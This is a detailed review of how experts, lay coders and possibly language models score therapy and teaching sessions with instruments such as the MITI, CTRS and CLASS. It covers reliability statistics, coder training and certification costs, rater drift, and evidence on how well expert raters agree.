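# Replacing Expert Raters of Session Quality with Trained Lay Coders and Language Models

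## How the quality of a session is scored

Session scoring means judging one complete professional conversation, such as a therapy hour, a consultation or a lesson, against a written instrument. A rater listens to a recording or reads a transcript and assigns numbers to things like how often the counsellor reflected back what the client said, or how well the therapist understood the patient. The rater usually has special training in the instrument and is often an experienced practitioner of the method. Such people are few and expensive to hire, so researchers and companies have tried cheaper raters, including students, people hired online for short tasks, and language models. Whether any of these can replace an expert depends partly on what the scores measure and partly on what counts as agreement between two raters.

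### Why people score recordings

The cheapest way to find out what happened in a session is to ask the practitioner. Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, compared 18 family therapists' reports of the techniques they used in 165 sessions with the scores of trained observers who worked from the recordings. The two matched fairly well overall (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the therapists overstated how much they had used the techniques when they saw one client alone, and for one technique, exploring family themes such as trust and loyalty, the match was only 0.31. Therapists also rate their own performance highly in general. Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, asked 229 Austrian psychotherapists to rate themselves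 from 0 (poorest) to 100 (best) relative to all psychotherapists, and the average answer was about 79.

A recording gets around this. Someone with no stake in the result can score it, and a second person can score it again.

Scoring sessions matters most in clinical trials, because a finding of no difference between two therapies means little if the therapists in both groups did much the same thing. *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder* therefore had the judges for each therapy also score sessions from 20 cases of the other, to confirm that a listener could tell the two apart. *Evaluating 20-session augmented depression therapy for complex depression (ADepT+) versus usual care* plans to record every session where the participant consents and have two assessors rate four randomly chosen sessions per therapist. The recordings will also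 support supervision.

Training programmes use the scores to see whether their teaching worked. The trial in *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* used a session score as its primary outcome, and its two outside coders did not know which training a clinician had received or whether a recording was made before or after it. Supervisors also use the instruments. The University of Edinburgh's *CBT* page offers a cognitive therapy scale to supervisors of its trainee clinical psychologists. The newest users are developers of AI systems. The company Lyssn produces such scores automatically as feedback on clinicians. A developer building a language model to conduct sessions could use the same scores to compare versions of the model or to train it.

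### Adherence and competence

All these users want to know about fidelity, which has two main parts, adherence and competence. *Evaluating Delivery of a CBT-Based Group Intervention for Schoolchildren With Emotional Problems* gives the usual definitions, in which adherence is the therapist's use of the prescribed procedures and competence is how well the therapist delivers them. A therapist who sets homework because the method calls for it is adhering to the method, but doing so competently includes choosing homework that suits the patient's problem. A therapist can show either one without the other, by following every step in the manual with little skill or by skilfully conducting a session of some other therapy.

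A non-expert with a checklist has a fair chance of correctly judging whether a procedure took place, but judging how well it went requires some idea of what a better version would have looked like.

### The MITI: counts and global ratings

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the practitioner draws out the client's own reasons for changing a behaviour, such as drinking, instead of supplying reasons. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is the most widely used standard for checking it in research and training, according to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of the method's use by vets. Its developers at the University of New Mexico's Center on Alcoholism, Substance Abuse and Addictions (CASAA) shortened it from a code that can take three passes through a recording. The drawback, according to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment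 Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* page, is that the shorter code leaves out the client's side of the conversation.

In the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014) tell the coder to listen once to a random 20-minute segment, knowing in advance which change the client is considering. With longer segments, coders had trouble sustaining attention and found it harder to form an overall judgment.

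During the segment, the coder tallies ten kinds of act by the practitioner, known as behaviour counts: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, asking a question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising the client's autonomy, and confronting. The coder records whether an act occurred, not whether it was a good idea. Much of the manual consists of rules for doubtful cases. The coder can assign each code only once per uninterrupted stretch of practitioner speech, so four questions in a row count as one. A coder who cannot decide between persuading and giving information records giving information. Earlier versions of the MITI separated open from closed questions, but version 4.2.1 puts them under one code.

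The coder also rates the whole segment from 1 to 5 on each of four global measures. These are partnership, empathy, how far the practitioner encouraged the client's talk in favour of change, and how far the practitioner avoided dwelling on reasons against it. The coder starts from 3 and moves up or down. Moyers and colleagues want each rating to reflect an overall impression, which the coder need not be able to break into parts.

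Users then compute summary scores. One is the ratio of reflections to questions, for which one reflection per question is "fair" and two are "good". Another is the percentage of reflections that are complex, which should be at least 40% for "fair" and 50% for "good". These thresholds come from expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues had no data to validate them, and the *From Persuasion to Partnership* review still describes them as a product of consensus.

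The MITI is deliberately simple. *Revised Global Scales* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2010), the manual for an older version, states that the MITI cannot detect expert or particularly sophisticated motivational interviewing, and that raters find the more complicated elements of practice very hard to score reliably. A substitute who matches the experts on the MITI has therefore matched them on a coarse measure. That may be enough for a trial, but it is weaker evidence that the substitute could tell a good counsellor from an outstanding one.

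### The CTRS: eleven judgments of skill

In cognitive therapy, now usually called cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the therapist and patient examine the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Aaron Beck and Jeffrey Young wrote the first version of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) in 1980, and the Beck Institute describes it as one of the most used tools in CBT practice, supervision, certification and research. The form in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) includes no behaviour counts and has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66.

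Six items cover general skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover the therapy itself: guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions), focus on the key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. The form describes what earns a 0, 2, 4 or 6 on each item, and the rater gives an odd number when a session falls between two descriptions.

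The homework item shows how one score combines adherence and competence. A therapist who never includes homework gets 0. Reviewing the last assignment and setting a standard new one earns 4, and a 6 requires an assignment that seems "custom tailored" to the patient. The low end of the scale mostly measures adherence, while the high end measures competence. The British revision of the *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001) makes this explicit by defining 0 as non-adherence and 6 as adherence with very high skill.

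Some of the instructions are demanding. For "strategy for change", the rater must judge the plan itself, disregarding how well the therapist carried it out and whether the patient changed. For "application of techniques", the rater must judge how well the therapist carried out a technique, even if it was the wrong choice. On every item, the rater must also allow for how difficult the patient seems. A rater probably couldn't do this without knowing what else the therapist might have tried.

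The most serious problem Young and Beck observed early on was a halo effect, in which a rater who thinks the therapist is good gives high marks on everything. They also found that some raters ignored the descriptions and relied on their own sense of what a 4 means, and that "understanding" was one of the hardest items to agree on. Decades later, the Beck Institute had 45 trained clinicians score the same session and got nearly as many different scores.

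The institute responded with a revision that looks more like a checklist. Miller (2022), in *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised Scoring Rubric*, keeps the 11 items but scores each from 0 to 3, largely by yes-or-no questions. The agenda item has five, such as whether the therapist checked the patient's mood, and a therapist who did all five gets a 2. The pass mark is 22 out of 33. Comparing studies requires knowing which form the raters used, because 22 on the original form is an average of 2 per item, which that form labels "mediocre". The British revision is easily confused with this one because its abbreviation is CTS-R rather than CTRS-R, but it has 12 items, according to James, Blackburn and Reichelt (2001) in *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)*.

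Teaching has comparable instruments. One of the best known is Robert Pianta and colleagues' Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS). The observer watches part of a lesson, then gives scores from 1 to 7 on dimensions such as the teacher's sensitivity to pupils and the quality of feedback. These are global ratings, so CLASS resembles the CTRS more than the MITI's behavior counts.

### One exchange, scored two ways

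In an invented exchange, a man whose doctor wants him to drink less says that his wife now counts his beers, and that the number is the first thing he hears when he gets home. The counsellor replies, "Home has stopped being a place where you can relax. What would you like to be different?"

On the MITI's behaviour counts, this reply is one complex reflection and one question. A coder needs little more than the definitions to score it. The first sentence repeats what the client said and adds meaning, since he never mentioned relaxing. Two coders might disagree about whether it adds enough meaning to be complex, but the rule is to code it as simple when in doubt, and it counts as a reflection either way.

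An Empathy rating of 4 requires accurate understanding, mostly of what the client has made explicit, while a 5 requires understanding of what the client means but has not yet said. The counsellor went beyond the man's words, so on this exchange alone one coder might give a 5. Another might give a 4, because it is not clear that the counsellor guessed right. The man may feel ashamed rather than harried, because he thinks his wife has a point. The coder has to listen to his tone, wait for his next remark, and weigh this exchange against the rest of the 20 minutes. If he answers, "No, she's right to count," the case for a high Empathy score gets weaker, but the tally does not change.

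The extra inference that global ratings require can make them less reliable. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* used an older MITI with five global ratings, found low agreement between raters on them, and dropped all five from the analysis but kept the behaviour counts. This is one trial, and it does not show that counts measure quality better. A counsellor can produce two reflections for every question and still miss the client's point in most of those reflections.

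### What it means for two raters to agree

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters score the same sessions. The crudest measure is percentage agreement, the share of sessions on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. Two raters who each pass 90% of sessions at random will agree about 82% of the time.

Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

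kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the two random raters and 1 for perfect agreement. It suits categories, such as pass or fail. Standard kappa compares two raters at a time. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* used more than two, so it averaged kappa over all the pairs.

Krippendorff's alpha addresses the same problem by measuring disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters, with missing ratings, and for categories, ranks or numerical scores. For numerical scores, a three-point difference between two ratings counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. In Krippendorff's example, the same ratings give an alpha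 of 0.74 when he treats them as categories and 0.85 when he treats them as numbers.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual statistic for numerical scores. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the real difference between sessions, and the rest is error. The ICC has two main versions. The absolute-agreement version counts systematic differences in raters' generosity as error, and the consistency version does not.

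Ordinary correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and a constant gap between them does not affect it.

Suppose an expert gives five sessions the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a substitute gives the same sessions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1.0, and so is the consistency ICC. Yet the two never once gave the same score. For the absolute-agreement ICC, the variance between sessions is 2.5, the variance due to the raters' different averages (3 and 4) is 0.5, and there is no other error:

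ICC = 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83

Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores is 0.80. Marino and colleagues classed 0.75 and above as "excellent", so this is an excellent substitute by their standard.

But if the pass mark is 4, the expert passes two sessions and the substitute passes three. They agree on four of the five sessions, or 80%. Chance alone would produce 48% agreement, so kappa is 0.62. If the substitute's score decides who gets a certificate, one practitioner in five receives one that the expert would have refused.

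The choice of statistic therefore depends on how the scores will be used. Consistency is enough for picking out the highest- and lowest-scoring sessions, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about ratings of photographs, and it applies equally to ratings of sessions. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs whenever they differ, since a gap between them is a sign that some rater scores systematically high or low.

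The ICC also depends on which sessions are included in the test. Without the best and worst of the five sessions, the expert's scores run from 2 to 4 and the substitute's from 3 to 5. The substitute still makes the same one-point error, but the variance between sessions falls from 2.5 to 1, which lowers the ICC to 0.67. ICCs from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, because a rater can look better or worse when a study includes more or fewer extreme sessions.

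The error in this example is easy to correct, because subtracting one point from each of the substitute's scores makes the two raters agree perfectly. Subtracting the same number from every score would not help if the substitute had put the five sessions in the wrong order.

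## What it takes to train and keep a certified coder

Traditionally, raters are trained to bring their scores into line with an expert's. A trainee reads the manual, practises on transcripts and recordings with an experienced trainer, and then takes a test. A coder who passes scores sessions alone, but a second coder scores some of the same sessions as a check, and the team keeps meeting so that its members do not gradually start to score differently. The hours this takes largely determine how much a cheaper rater could save.

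### Learning the instrument

*Advancing Methods for Reliably Assessing Motivational Interviewing Fidelity* (Lord, Can and colleagues, 2015) describes training for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), the longer code on which the MITI is based. A MISC coder divides the whole conversation into utterances, each a complete thought, and labels every one. Labels for the client's utterances include giving a reason to change and committing to change. Trainees have to learn where one thought stops and the next starts, as well as which label fits. Two coders who divide a speech in different places will produce different numbers of labels even when they agree about what the client meant.

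Training usually starts with transcripts, which trainees and an expert divide and label together. The two research assistants in *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* worked through fictional transcripts, first labelling the counsellor's utterances, then sorting the client's talk about change into types, then giving global ratings.

Lord and colleagues' three trainees were undergraduates and recent graduates with no background in counselling. Their two trainers had trained coding teams before and belonged to the international Motivational Interviewing Network of Trainers. Training took five weeks of one-hour meetings, with coding homework between them, and used 11 recorded sessions. The trainees then practised for another four weeks because the transcripts of the study's own sessions were not ready. Those transcripts had almost no punctuation, because a question mark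 would have shown the coder that an utterance was a question.

Trainee classroom observers often arrive with firm views about good teaching. In *Foundations of Observation*, Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) write that training them can be as much about dropping old habits as about learning definitions. They recommend exercises in telling evidence from opinion, and they encouraged their own observers to keep a list of features that might lead them to score a lesson too high or too low.

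### How many hours training takes

Researchers seldom describe in detail how they train coders. *Observational Coding Training Methods for CBT Treatment Fidelity* (Rodriguez-Quintana and Lewis, 2018) reviewed 81 articles on CBT for depression. About a quarter reported between 10 and 50 hours of training, 90% did not describe the trainer, and 28% did not describe the raters.

Training time varies widely among the motivational interviewing studies that report it. In *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders*, two PhD students had half a day of face-to-face MITI training, followed by supervised practice. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* says the manual for an older version of the MITI suggests more than 40 hours of training, and probably weekly group coding after that. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent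 motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* reports that every coder in the permanent MITI coding group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm does 120 hours. For the MISC, *Medication adherence in patients with schizophrenia* reports 37 hours, on a version that borrowed from a related code, and *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* reports about 80.

Part of this spread probably reflects how long the coders stay. Two of the Karolinska group's coders had worked there since 2009 and 2010, according to *Motivational interviewing may facilitate professional interactions with inspectees during environmental inspections*, so the group could justify a long initial training by the years of coding that followed. A trial that needs only 22 transcripts scored, as the eating disorders study did, has too little coding to justify the same training.

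Raters of cognitive therapy tend to report shorter training, but most of them already know the therapy. The five raters in Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, had used cognitive therapy for 3.4 years on average. They received at least two days of training and then had to score at least 15 practice tapes and reach consensus. Fifteen tapes of 50 minutes each would take another 12.5 hours just to watch. The four raters in Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, met for five to ten 90-minute sessions, or 7.5 to 15 hours, and scored 12 practice recordings. All four had advanced training in psychotherapy and had used the full scale before.

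Some reported training hours for raters cover how to deliver a treatment, not how to rate it. In *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Gutermann, Schreiber and colleagues, 2015), the two raters had 46 hours of intensive training in delivering the treatment, and both had also used it with patients under supervision. Their practice with the rating scales consisted of ten videos. Lay coders would start with none of that background, so ten videos is a poor guide to how much practice they would need.

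### The certification test

Lord and colleagues tested their three trainees by having each code the same 12 sessions separately. The ICC was 0.50 or higher for 72% of the codes and 0.75 or higher for 34%. This agreement was good by the standards of earlier MISC studies, and the team went on to code the real sessions.

But this kind of test only compares the trainees with one another. If all three had learned the same wrong definition of a complex reflection, they would still have agreed and passed. A test against reference scores would reveal the mistake, if trustworthy reference scores exist.

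Master codes, the expert scores that everyone else has to match, are expensive to produce. Joe and colleagues worked for ETS, the testing organisation that ran the scoring for the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a study of about 3,000 American teachers. Experts scored at least 50 videos for each instrument. Each expert scored a lesson alone, noting the time of every piece of evidence, then met the others to discuss their differences and agree on one score. The master codes are therefore the outcome of a discussion, even though they serve as a gold standard. Joe and colleagues advise changing the pairings regularly, because two experts who always work together can drift in the same direction without noticing, and an assertive expert can talk a partner into agreement.

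The company Teachstone runs the certification test for CLASS, the classroom instrument scored from 1 to 7. The trainee watches five videos of 15 to 20 minutes and scores each one on every dimension. At least 80% of the scores must be within one point of the master codes, which means 40 out of 50 for the ten-dimension preschool version. At least two of the five scores on each dimension must also be within one point, so nobody can pass while getting a dimension wrong almost every time.

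Scoring within one point of the master code is a fairly loose requirement. Two scores picked at random on a seven-point scale will meet it 39% of the time, and a trainee who gave everything a 4 would meet it whenever the master code was 3, 4 or 5. Joe and colleagues warn about this strategy and recommend that such tests also require a minimum share of exact matches. They also advise leaving out borderline performances, which makes sense for a fair test but means that a certified coder has mostly shown skill on the clearer cases.

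The pass mark can depend on a project's schedule. The MET project began with the 80% rule for CLASS but had a large volume of video to score in time for its analysis, so it lowered the mark to 70% to let more raters pass. More of the raters who passed then needed help. Every rater also had to pass a calibration test, with coaching where necessary, before scoring any of the study's videos. Raters who failed certification could try once more on a parallel set of videos, and those who failed again could not score for the project.

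A trainee who fails Teachstone's certification test three times must take the course again. The course lasts three days and costs $994 online, including the test, according to Teachstone's *Pre-K–3rd CLASS 2nd Edition Observation Training (Hybrid)*. The University of Minnesota's Center for Early Education and Development charges $600 for an in-person version, and its *CLASS 2nd Edition Pre-K-3rd Observer Certification Training* (2026) lists 18 hours for the course and about 8 for the test. A certificate lasts one year, and renewing it requires passing another test in the same format. Teachstone's *CLASS Recertification* page gives the price of that test as $125 without new manuals.

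### Double coding and drift

The way coders score sessions changes after they are certified. Joe and colleagues describe rater drift as a shift towards leniency, severity or even greater accuracy, and any of these makes it harder to compare sessions from January with sessions from June. To detect drift in one coder, a supervisor can slip in sessions that an expert has already scored. If a whole team drifts together, its members will still agree with one another, so the supervisor needs to have them rescore sessions from months earlier and check whether the scores have changed.

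Some instruments have fixed rules for keeping coders calibrated. Fairfax County's *RRCA Local VQB5 CLASS Observer Guide* (2026) requires observers to complete a calibration exercise six months after each certification. Karolinska's MITI coders score together every week and double-code 12 randomly chosen recordings twice a year.

Lord and colleagues gave each coder five to seven sessions a week, mixing sessions from all five original trials so that any drift would affect the trials equally. All three coders scored the same 21% of the 148 sessions. Coders also scored 17% of the sessions a second time, two to six months later, and agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly better than they agreed with one another. Lord and colleagues suggest that the coders may have moved from personal definitions towards the group's, or that the MISC may be too complicated for one person to apply the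 same way twice. If the second explanation is right, more training would not help much.

The double-coded sessions are a useful check on reliability only if the second score is independent. Gutermann and colleagues' two raters compared their scores on every fifth video and discussed the differences, but didn't change the scores. If they had, the published reliability would have partly reflected agreement they reached through discussion.

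Agreement between coders also depends on whether the team compares session totals or single utterances. The MISC labels utterances, but most studies check only whether two coders reached similar totals for the session. For statements in which the client commits to change, Lord and colleagues found an ICC of 0.44 on the totals and a kappa of 0.01 on the utterances. The coders counted roughly similar numbers of commitments but hardly ever picked out the same ones. Totals may be good enough for a trial that reports totals, but a supervisor who wants to show a counsellor exactly when a client committed to change needs coders who agree on the utterance.

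Some teams have two coders score every session and average the scores, which reduces error as well as measuring it. In Ginzburg and colleagues' study, two raters scored each of 68 sessions, and the ICC for their averaged competence scores was 0.84. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the ICC for a single rater would have been about 0.72. Using a second rater doubled the scoring time, and Ginzburg and colleagues doubt that training courses need one once their assessors agree reasonably well.

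The best evidence that passing a test is not enough comes from preschools in Louisiana. In *Measuring the Quality of Teacher-Child Interactions at Scale*, Vitiello, Bassok and colleagues (2016) compared CLASS observers from a research team with local observers in the same 85 classrooms. Everyone had taken the same course and passed the same test. The research team also had a day of live practice with an experienced coder, two calibration sessions, and frequent double coding followed by discussion. The local observers got whatever their parish provided, and only three of the five parishes did any double coding.

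The researchers agreed well with one another (ICCs of 0.81 to 0.90), but correlations between the two teams were only 0.19 to 0.40. The state sorts classrooms into four quality categories, and the teams chose the same category for 55% of the classrooms. The local team rated nine classrooms "excellent" and the research team rated two others.

The missing support does not explain all of the difference between the two teams' scores. The teams scored on different days, and a class can vary from day to day. In four of the five parishes, observers at least sometimes knew the teachers they were scoring. The local scores were still informative, since children in classrooms that the local team rated higher made larger gains in literacy and maths. But another certified team might have put nearly half the classrooms in a different category, which matters when a state withdraws funding on the basis of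 these categories.

### What a scored session costs

Scoring a session takes longer than listening to it. In *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion*, MISC coding took three times the length of the recording, so a 45-minute session needed more than two hours. *Rate My Therapist*, a paper on detecting empathy automatically, cites two estimates for coding a 20-minute segment of motivational interviewing: 85 minutes, including training time, and 90 to 120 minutes. By contrast, the raters in the eating disorders study needed about 30 minutes per transcript.

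The cost of a session in coder-hours has a part that shrinks as the number of sessions grows and a part that does not:

coder-hours per session = (training hours / number of sessions) + scoring hours × (1 + share double-coded)

If training takes 40 hours, scoring a session takes one hour, and a second person scores 20% of the sessions, then 100 sessions require 1.6 coder-hours each (0.4 for training and 1.2 for scoring). With 1,000 sessions, training falls to 0.04 hours per session and the total to 1.24. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that is $40 per session for 100 sessions and $31 for 1,000.

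This assumes that the second coder is already trained. If not, the project has to train two people, and probably more, because some trainees fail and some coders leave. *Rate My Therapist* mentions coders quitting or graduating as a reason the cost per session does not keep falling as a project grows. In the table, every trainee takes 40 hours, including those who fail.

| People trained | Coder-hours per session, 100 sessions | Coder-hours per session, 1,000 sessions |
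|---|---|---|
| One, with a trained second coder available | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| Two, both of whom pass | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Three, one of whom fails | 2.40 | 1.32 |
| Four, one of whom fails and one of whom leaves | 2.80 | 1.36 |

For a small study, failures and departures can therefore matter more than any other factor. At 1,000 sessions they make little difference, unless coders leave so often that the project is always training replacements. A trainee who fails repeatedly costs more than the table shows. By the Minnesota centre's figures, a trainee who passes CLASS at the first attempt spends about 26 hours on the course and the test, while one who fails three times, retakes the course and then passes spends 68. At Teachstone's list price, retaking the course also means paying $994 twice.

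The calculation also leaves out the meetings and the trainer, whose hours cost more than a student's. Karolinska's coders had a three-hour training meeting every week. For a coder who scored six sessions a week, about the pace of Lord and colleagues' team, that would add half an hour per session. This is more than the initial training adds when it is spread over 100 sessions, and unlike the initial training, it doesn't fall as the total number of sessions grows.

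With a slower instrument, scoring takes most of the coder's time. *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* reports 80 hours of training and 2.25 hours to score a 45-minute session. At those rates, with 20% of sessions double coded, each session takes 3.5 coder-hours, including training, if there are 100 sessions and 2.78 if there are 1,000. A company that wants to score every session it records would therefore save little by shortening the training. It would have to reduce the scoring time per session or pay less for each hour.

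Whether the extra hours are justified depends on the decision that follows. Dunn, Darnell and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?*, simulated 10,000 counsellors with known true ratios of reflections to questions and set the cut-off at one reflection per question. When the reliability of the scores was 0.50, 11% of all counsellors passed when they should have failed, compared with 4% at 0.90. Wrongful failures fell only from 3% to 2%, because the average counsellor was well above the cut-off. Seven fewer mistaken passes per hundred counsellors is a large gain for an organisation selecting future trainers, but it may matter little to a clinic choosing which skill to cover in its next workshop.

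### Saving time with the same raters

A project can keep its raters and still cut costs by having them listen to less of each session or score fewer things. The MITI limits listening to 20-minute segments. *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?* (Gargani and Strong, 2014) reports a study of teaching that did both. After four hours of training, raters scored 20 minutes of one lesson on a six-item scale. They identified effective teachers at least as well as raters using established instruments with ten times as many items.

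Alfonsson and colleagues did something similar for CBT. They merged the 12 items of the revised Cognitive Therapy Scale into four, covering the structure of the session, the therapeutic relationship, the therapist's understanding of the patient's problem, and how the therapist works toward change. Raters heard five minutes each from the beginning, middle and end rather than the whole session. The choice of minutes matters because some skills appear only at certain points. A rater who hears only the opening cannot judge how the therapist sets homework at the end.

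The four raters scored samples from 50 sessions, with three raters on each. Two experienced supervisors had already scored the full sessions on the full scale. Individual raters' agreement with the supervisors' scores ranged from an ICC of 0.71 to 0.88 on the four items, and from 0.83 to 0.93 on the total. The raters agreed somewhat less with one another, at 0.64 to 0.79 on the items.

Each rating took about 20 minutes. With the same 40 hours of training and 20% double coding as in the earlier calculation, that comes to 0.8 coder-hours per session for 100 sessions and 0.44 for 1,000. This cuts coder time by half in the small study and almost two-thirds in the large one, even without replacing experts with students.

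Coders who had learned CBT only from the scoring manual might do worse than these raters. Three of the four raters taught CBT at university and supervised therapists, so they may have been able to fill in from experience what a 15-minute sample leaves out. The sessions came from six therapists, and no item on either scale received the top score of 6. This narrow range probably lowered the ICCs, but it also means the study did not test whether raters can recognise outstanding therapy with the short scale.

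A shorter scale also gives less useful feedback. Guided discovery and homework have separate items on the full scale but share one on the short scale. A therapist who is excellent at guided discovery but neglects homework could get a middling score, and a supervisor would not know from the score which skill to work on.

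## The case for experienced practitioners as raters

The main argument for hiring experienced practitioners as raters is that judging competence takes clinical experience. A competent therapist does what is right for the client at that moment, which may not be the next step in the manual. To judge a choice, a rater has to know what else the therapist could have done. When the therapist leaves out a step, the rater has to tell whether that was an oversight or a good decision.

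Suppose a patient tells her CBT therapist at the start of a session that her brother died on Tuesday. The therapist drops the agenda, never mentions last week's homework, and spends the hour listening. A coder with a checklist would mark the agenda and the homework as missing. An experienced therapist might think that reviewing the homework would have been a serious mistake. If the patient had had an ordinary week, the same omissions would probably be a lapse.

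### What the experts say

For *Expert Insight into the Assessment of Competence in Cognitive behavioural Therapy*, Muse and McManus (2016) interviewed 19 British experts who had practised CBT for 13 to 34 years and had assessed other therapists. The experts did not want to reward what one of them called a "CBT technician", who applies techniques mechanically. Another said a good therapist is "a bit like a chameleon", adjusting to the patient and the disorder. A third said that technical skill, knowledge of theory and the ability to put theory into practice are each "not enough", because the therapist also has to do this within a good relationship with the patient.

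They disagreed about who can judge competence. Some thought a novice could recognise a technique, but only someone with CBT expertise could tell whether the therapist had used it skilfully and whether it suited the patient. One said that a less experienced person could probably "pick up on adherence" but that "identifying competence is a trickier matter". Another argued that "someone intelligent, conscientious but not necessarily a therapist" could do it, given proper training and a scale that described the expected behaviour well enough.

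The case for using experienced practitioners as raters depends mainly on whether anyone can write down what they know. If so, a lay coder can learn it from a manual. One expert doubted this, saying of therapy skill that "I know it when I see it". Even if nobody can write it down, a coder might learn it from enough scored examples, much as the experts presumably learned it from enough patients.

Part of the experts' advantage may also come from knowing the case. The people Muse and McManus interviewed wanted to know the session number, the patient's problem and goals, and the therapist's formulation (the working explanation of what keeps the problem going). They also wanted raters to allow for how difficult the patient was, since "some patients will make stars of us all". An organisation can give this information to any rater, though a lay coder may not know how to use it. The practitioner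 who knows most about a case is usually the therapist's supervisor, and supervisors generally give higher ratings than independent raters.

All this suggests that a non-expert would miss things, but the interviewees also had doubts about whether two experts would agree. One remarked that there are "lots of different ways to get to the top of the mountain". They expected the most disagreement over patients who do not fit a single diagnosis, and they listed poor agreement between raters among the faults of the Cognitive Therapy Scale and its British revision, the CTS-R.

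### Six experts scoring alone

Tony Roth, one of the experts interviewed, later tested how well such raters agree. In *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019), six clinical psychologists scored the same 25 recordings without seeing one another's scores. All were accredited CBT therapists who taught on a university diploma in CBT, where marking trainees' recordings was part of their job. They averaged 7.6 years' experience as clinicians and four as tutors.

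The recordings lasted about 50 minutes each and came from 14 trainees on the diploma, who were treating adults with depression or an anxiety disorder. The raters knew the CTS-R well and met yearly to keep their scoring on it consistent. They also used two new scales from University College London (UCL), one for skills specific to CBT and one for generic skills such as building a relationship with the patient. Their training on these was brief because UCL intended the scales for everyday use. The ICCs below measure absolute agreement for a single rater's total score.

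| Scale | ICC, six raters (95% interval) | Average correlation between two raters | ICC without the outlying rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-R | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.62) | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| UCL, CBT skills | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.60) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| UCL, generic skills | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.48) | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Less than half of the variance in CTS-R scores reflected differences between the sessions. Differences in raters' strictness explain little of the rest, so adjusting for them would barely have helped. The average correlation between raters, which these differences don't affect, was only 0.44.

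One rater agreed poorly with the others on all three scales, and leaving her out raises the CTS-R figure to 0.52. But nothing in the data shows that she was wrong. She had the same kind of qualifications as the others, and a course that had her as its only rater would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

All the sessions came from trainees on one course, and this narrow range probably lowered the ICCs. The intervals are also wide because there were only 25 sessions. Still, a course deciding which of its trainees should qualify would be rating a similar range. Roth and colleagues conclude that the scales remain useful for feedback but should not be used to make pass/fail decisions without extra checks, such as a second marker who does not know the first one's score.

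### What the experts disagree about

Roth and colleagues calculated agreement only for total scores, so their results do not show which items were hardest to rate. But they asked the raters to explain every rating, and the explanations show why the ratings differed.

When a therapist used a skill well at one point in the session and badly at another, some raters averaged the two, while others scored the best example or the worst. Therapists also sometimes set up a technique correctly but applied it to something that was not central to the patient's problem. Some raters gave them a low score for choosing the wrong target, and others gave them a high score for the skilful set-up. Occasionally a rater noticed that the therapist had missed an important theme, which changed her view of the techniques that followed.

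The manual could include a line on how to rate uneven skill. The missed themes are a harder problem, because noticing them is an expert's job. If only one rater out of six notices that the patient keeps returning to a fear the therapist never picks up, she may be the only one who is right. Her insight counts as error in an agreement statistic, and the other raters might talk her out of it in a consensus meeting.

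The original CTRS scores the plan ("strategy for change") and the execution ("application of techniques") separately to try to account for well-executed techniques aimed at the wrong target. In practice, experts hardly separate the two. In *The Structure of Competence*, Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) analysed CTRS scores that 31 doctoral-level experts had given to 1,264 sessions by 413 therapists. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The two items fell in the same group, each with a loading of 0.96, which implies a correlation of about 0.92 between them across sessions by the same therapist.

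Therapists who choose a strategy well may also execute it well, and a therapist with no strategy has little technique to show. Alternatively, the raters may have formed one impression and used it for both scores. Because only one expert scored each session, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. If the raters did confuse choice with execution, a substitute that correctly distinguished them would look worse when compared with the experts.

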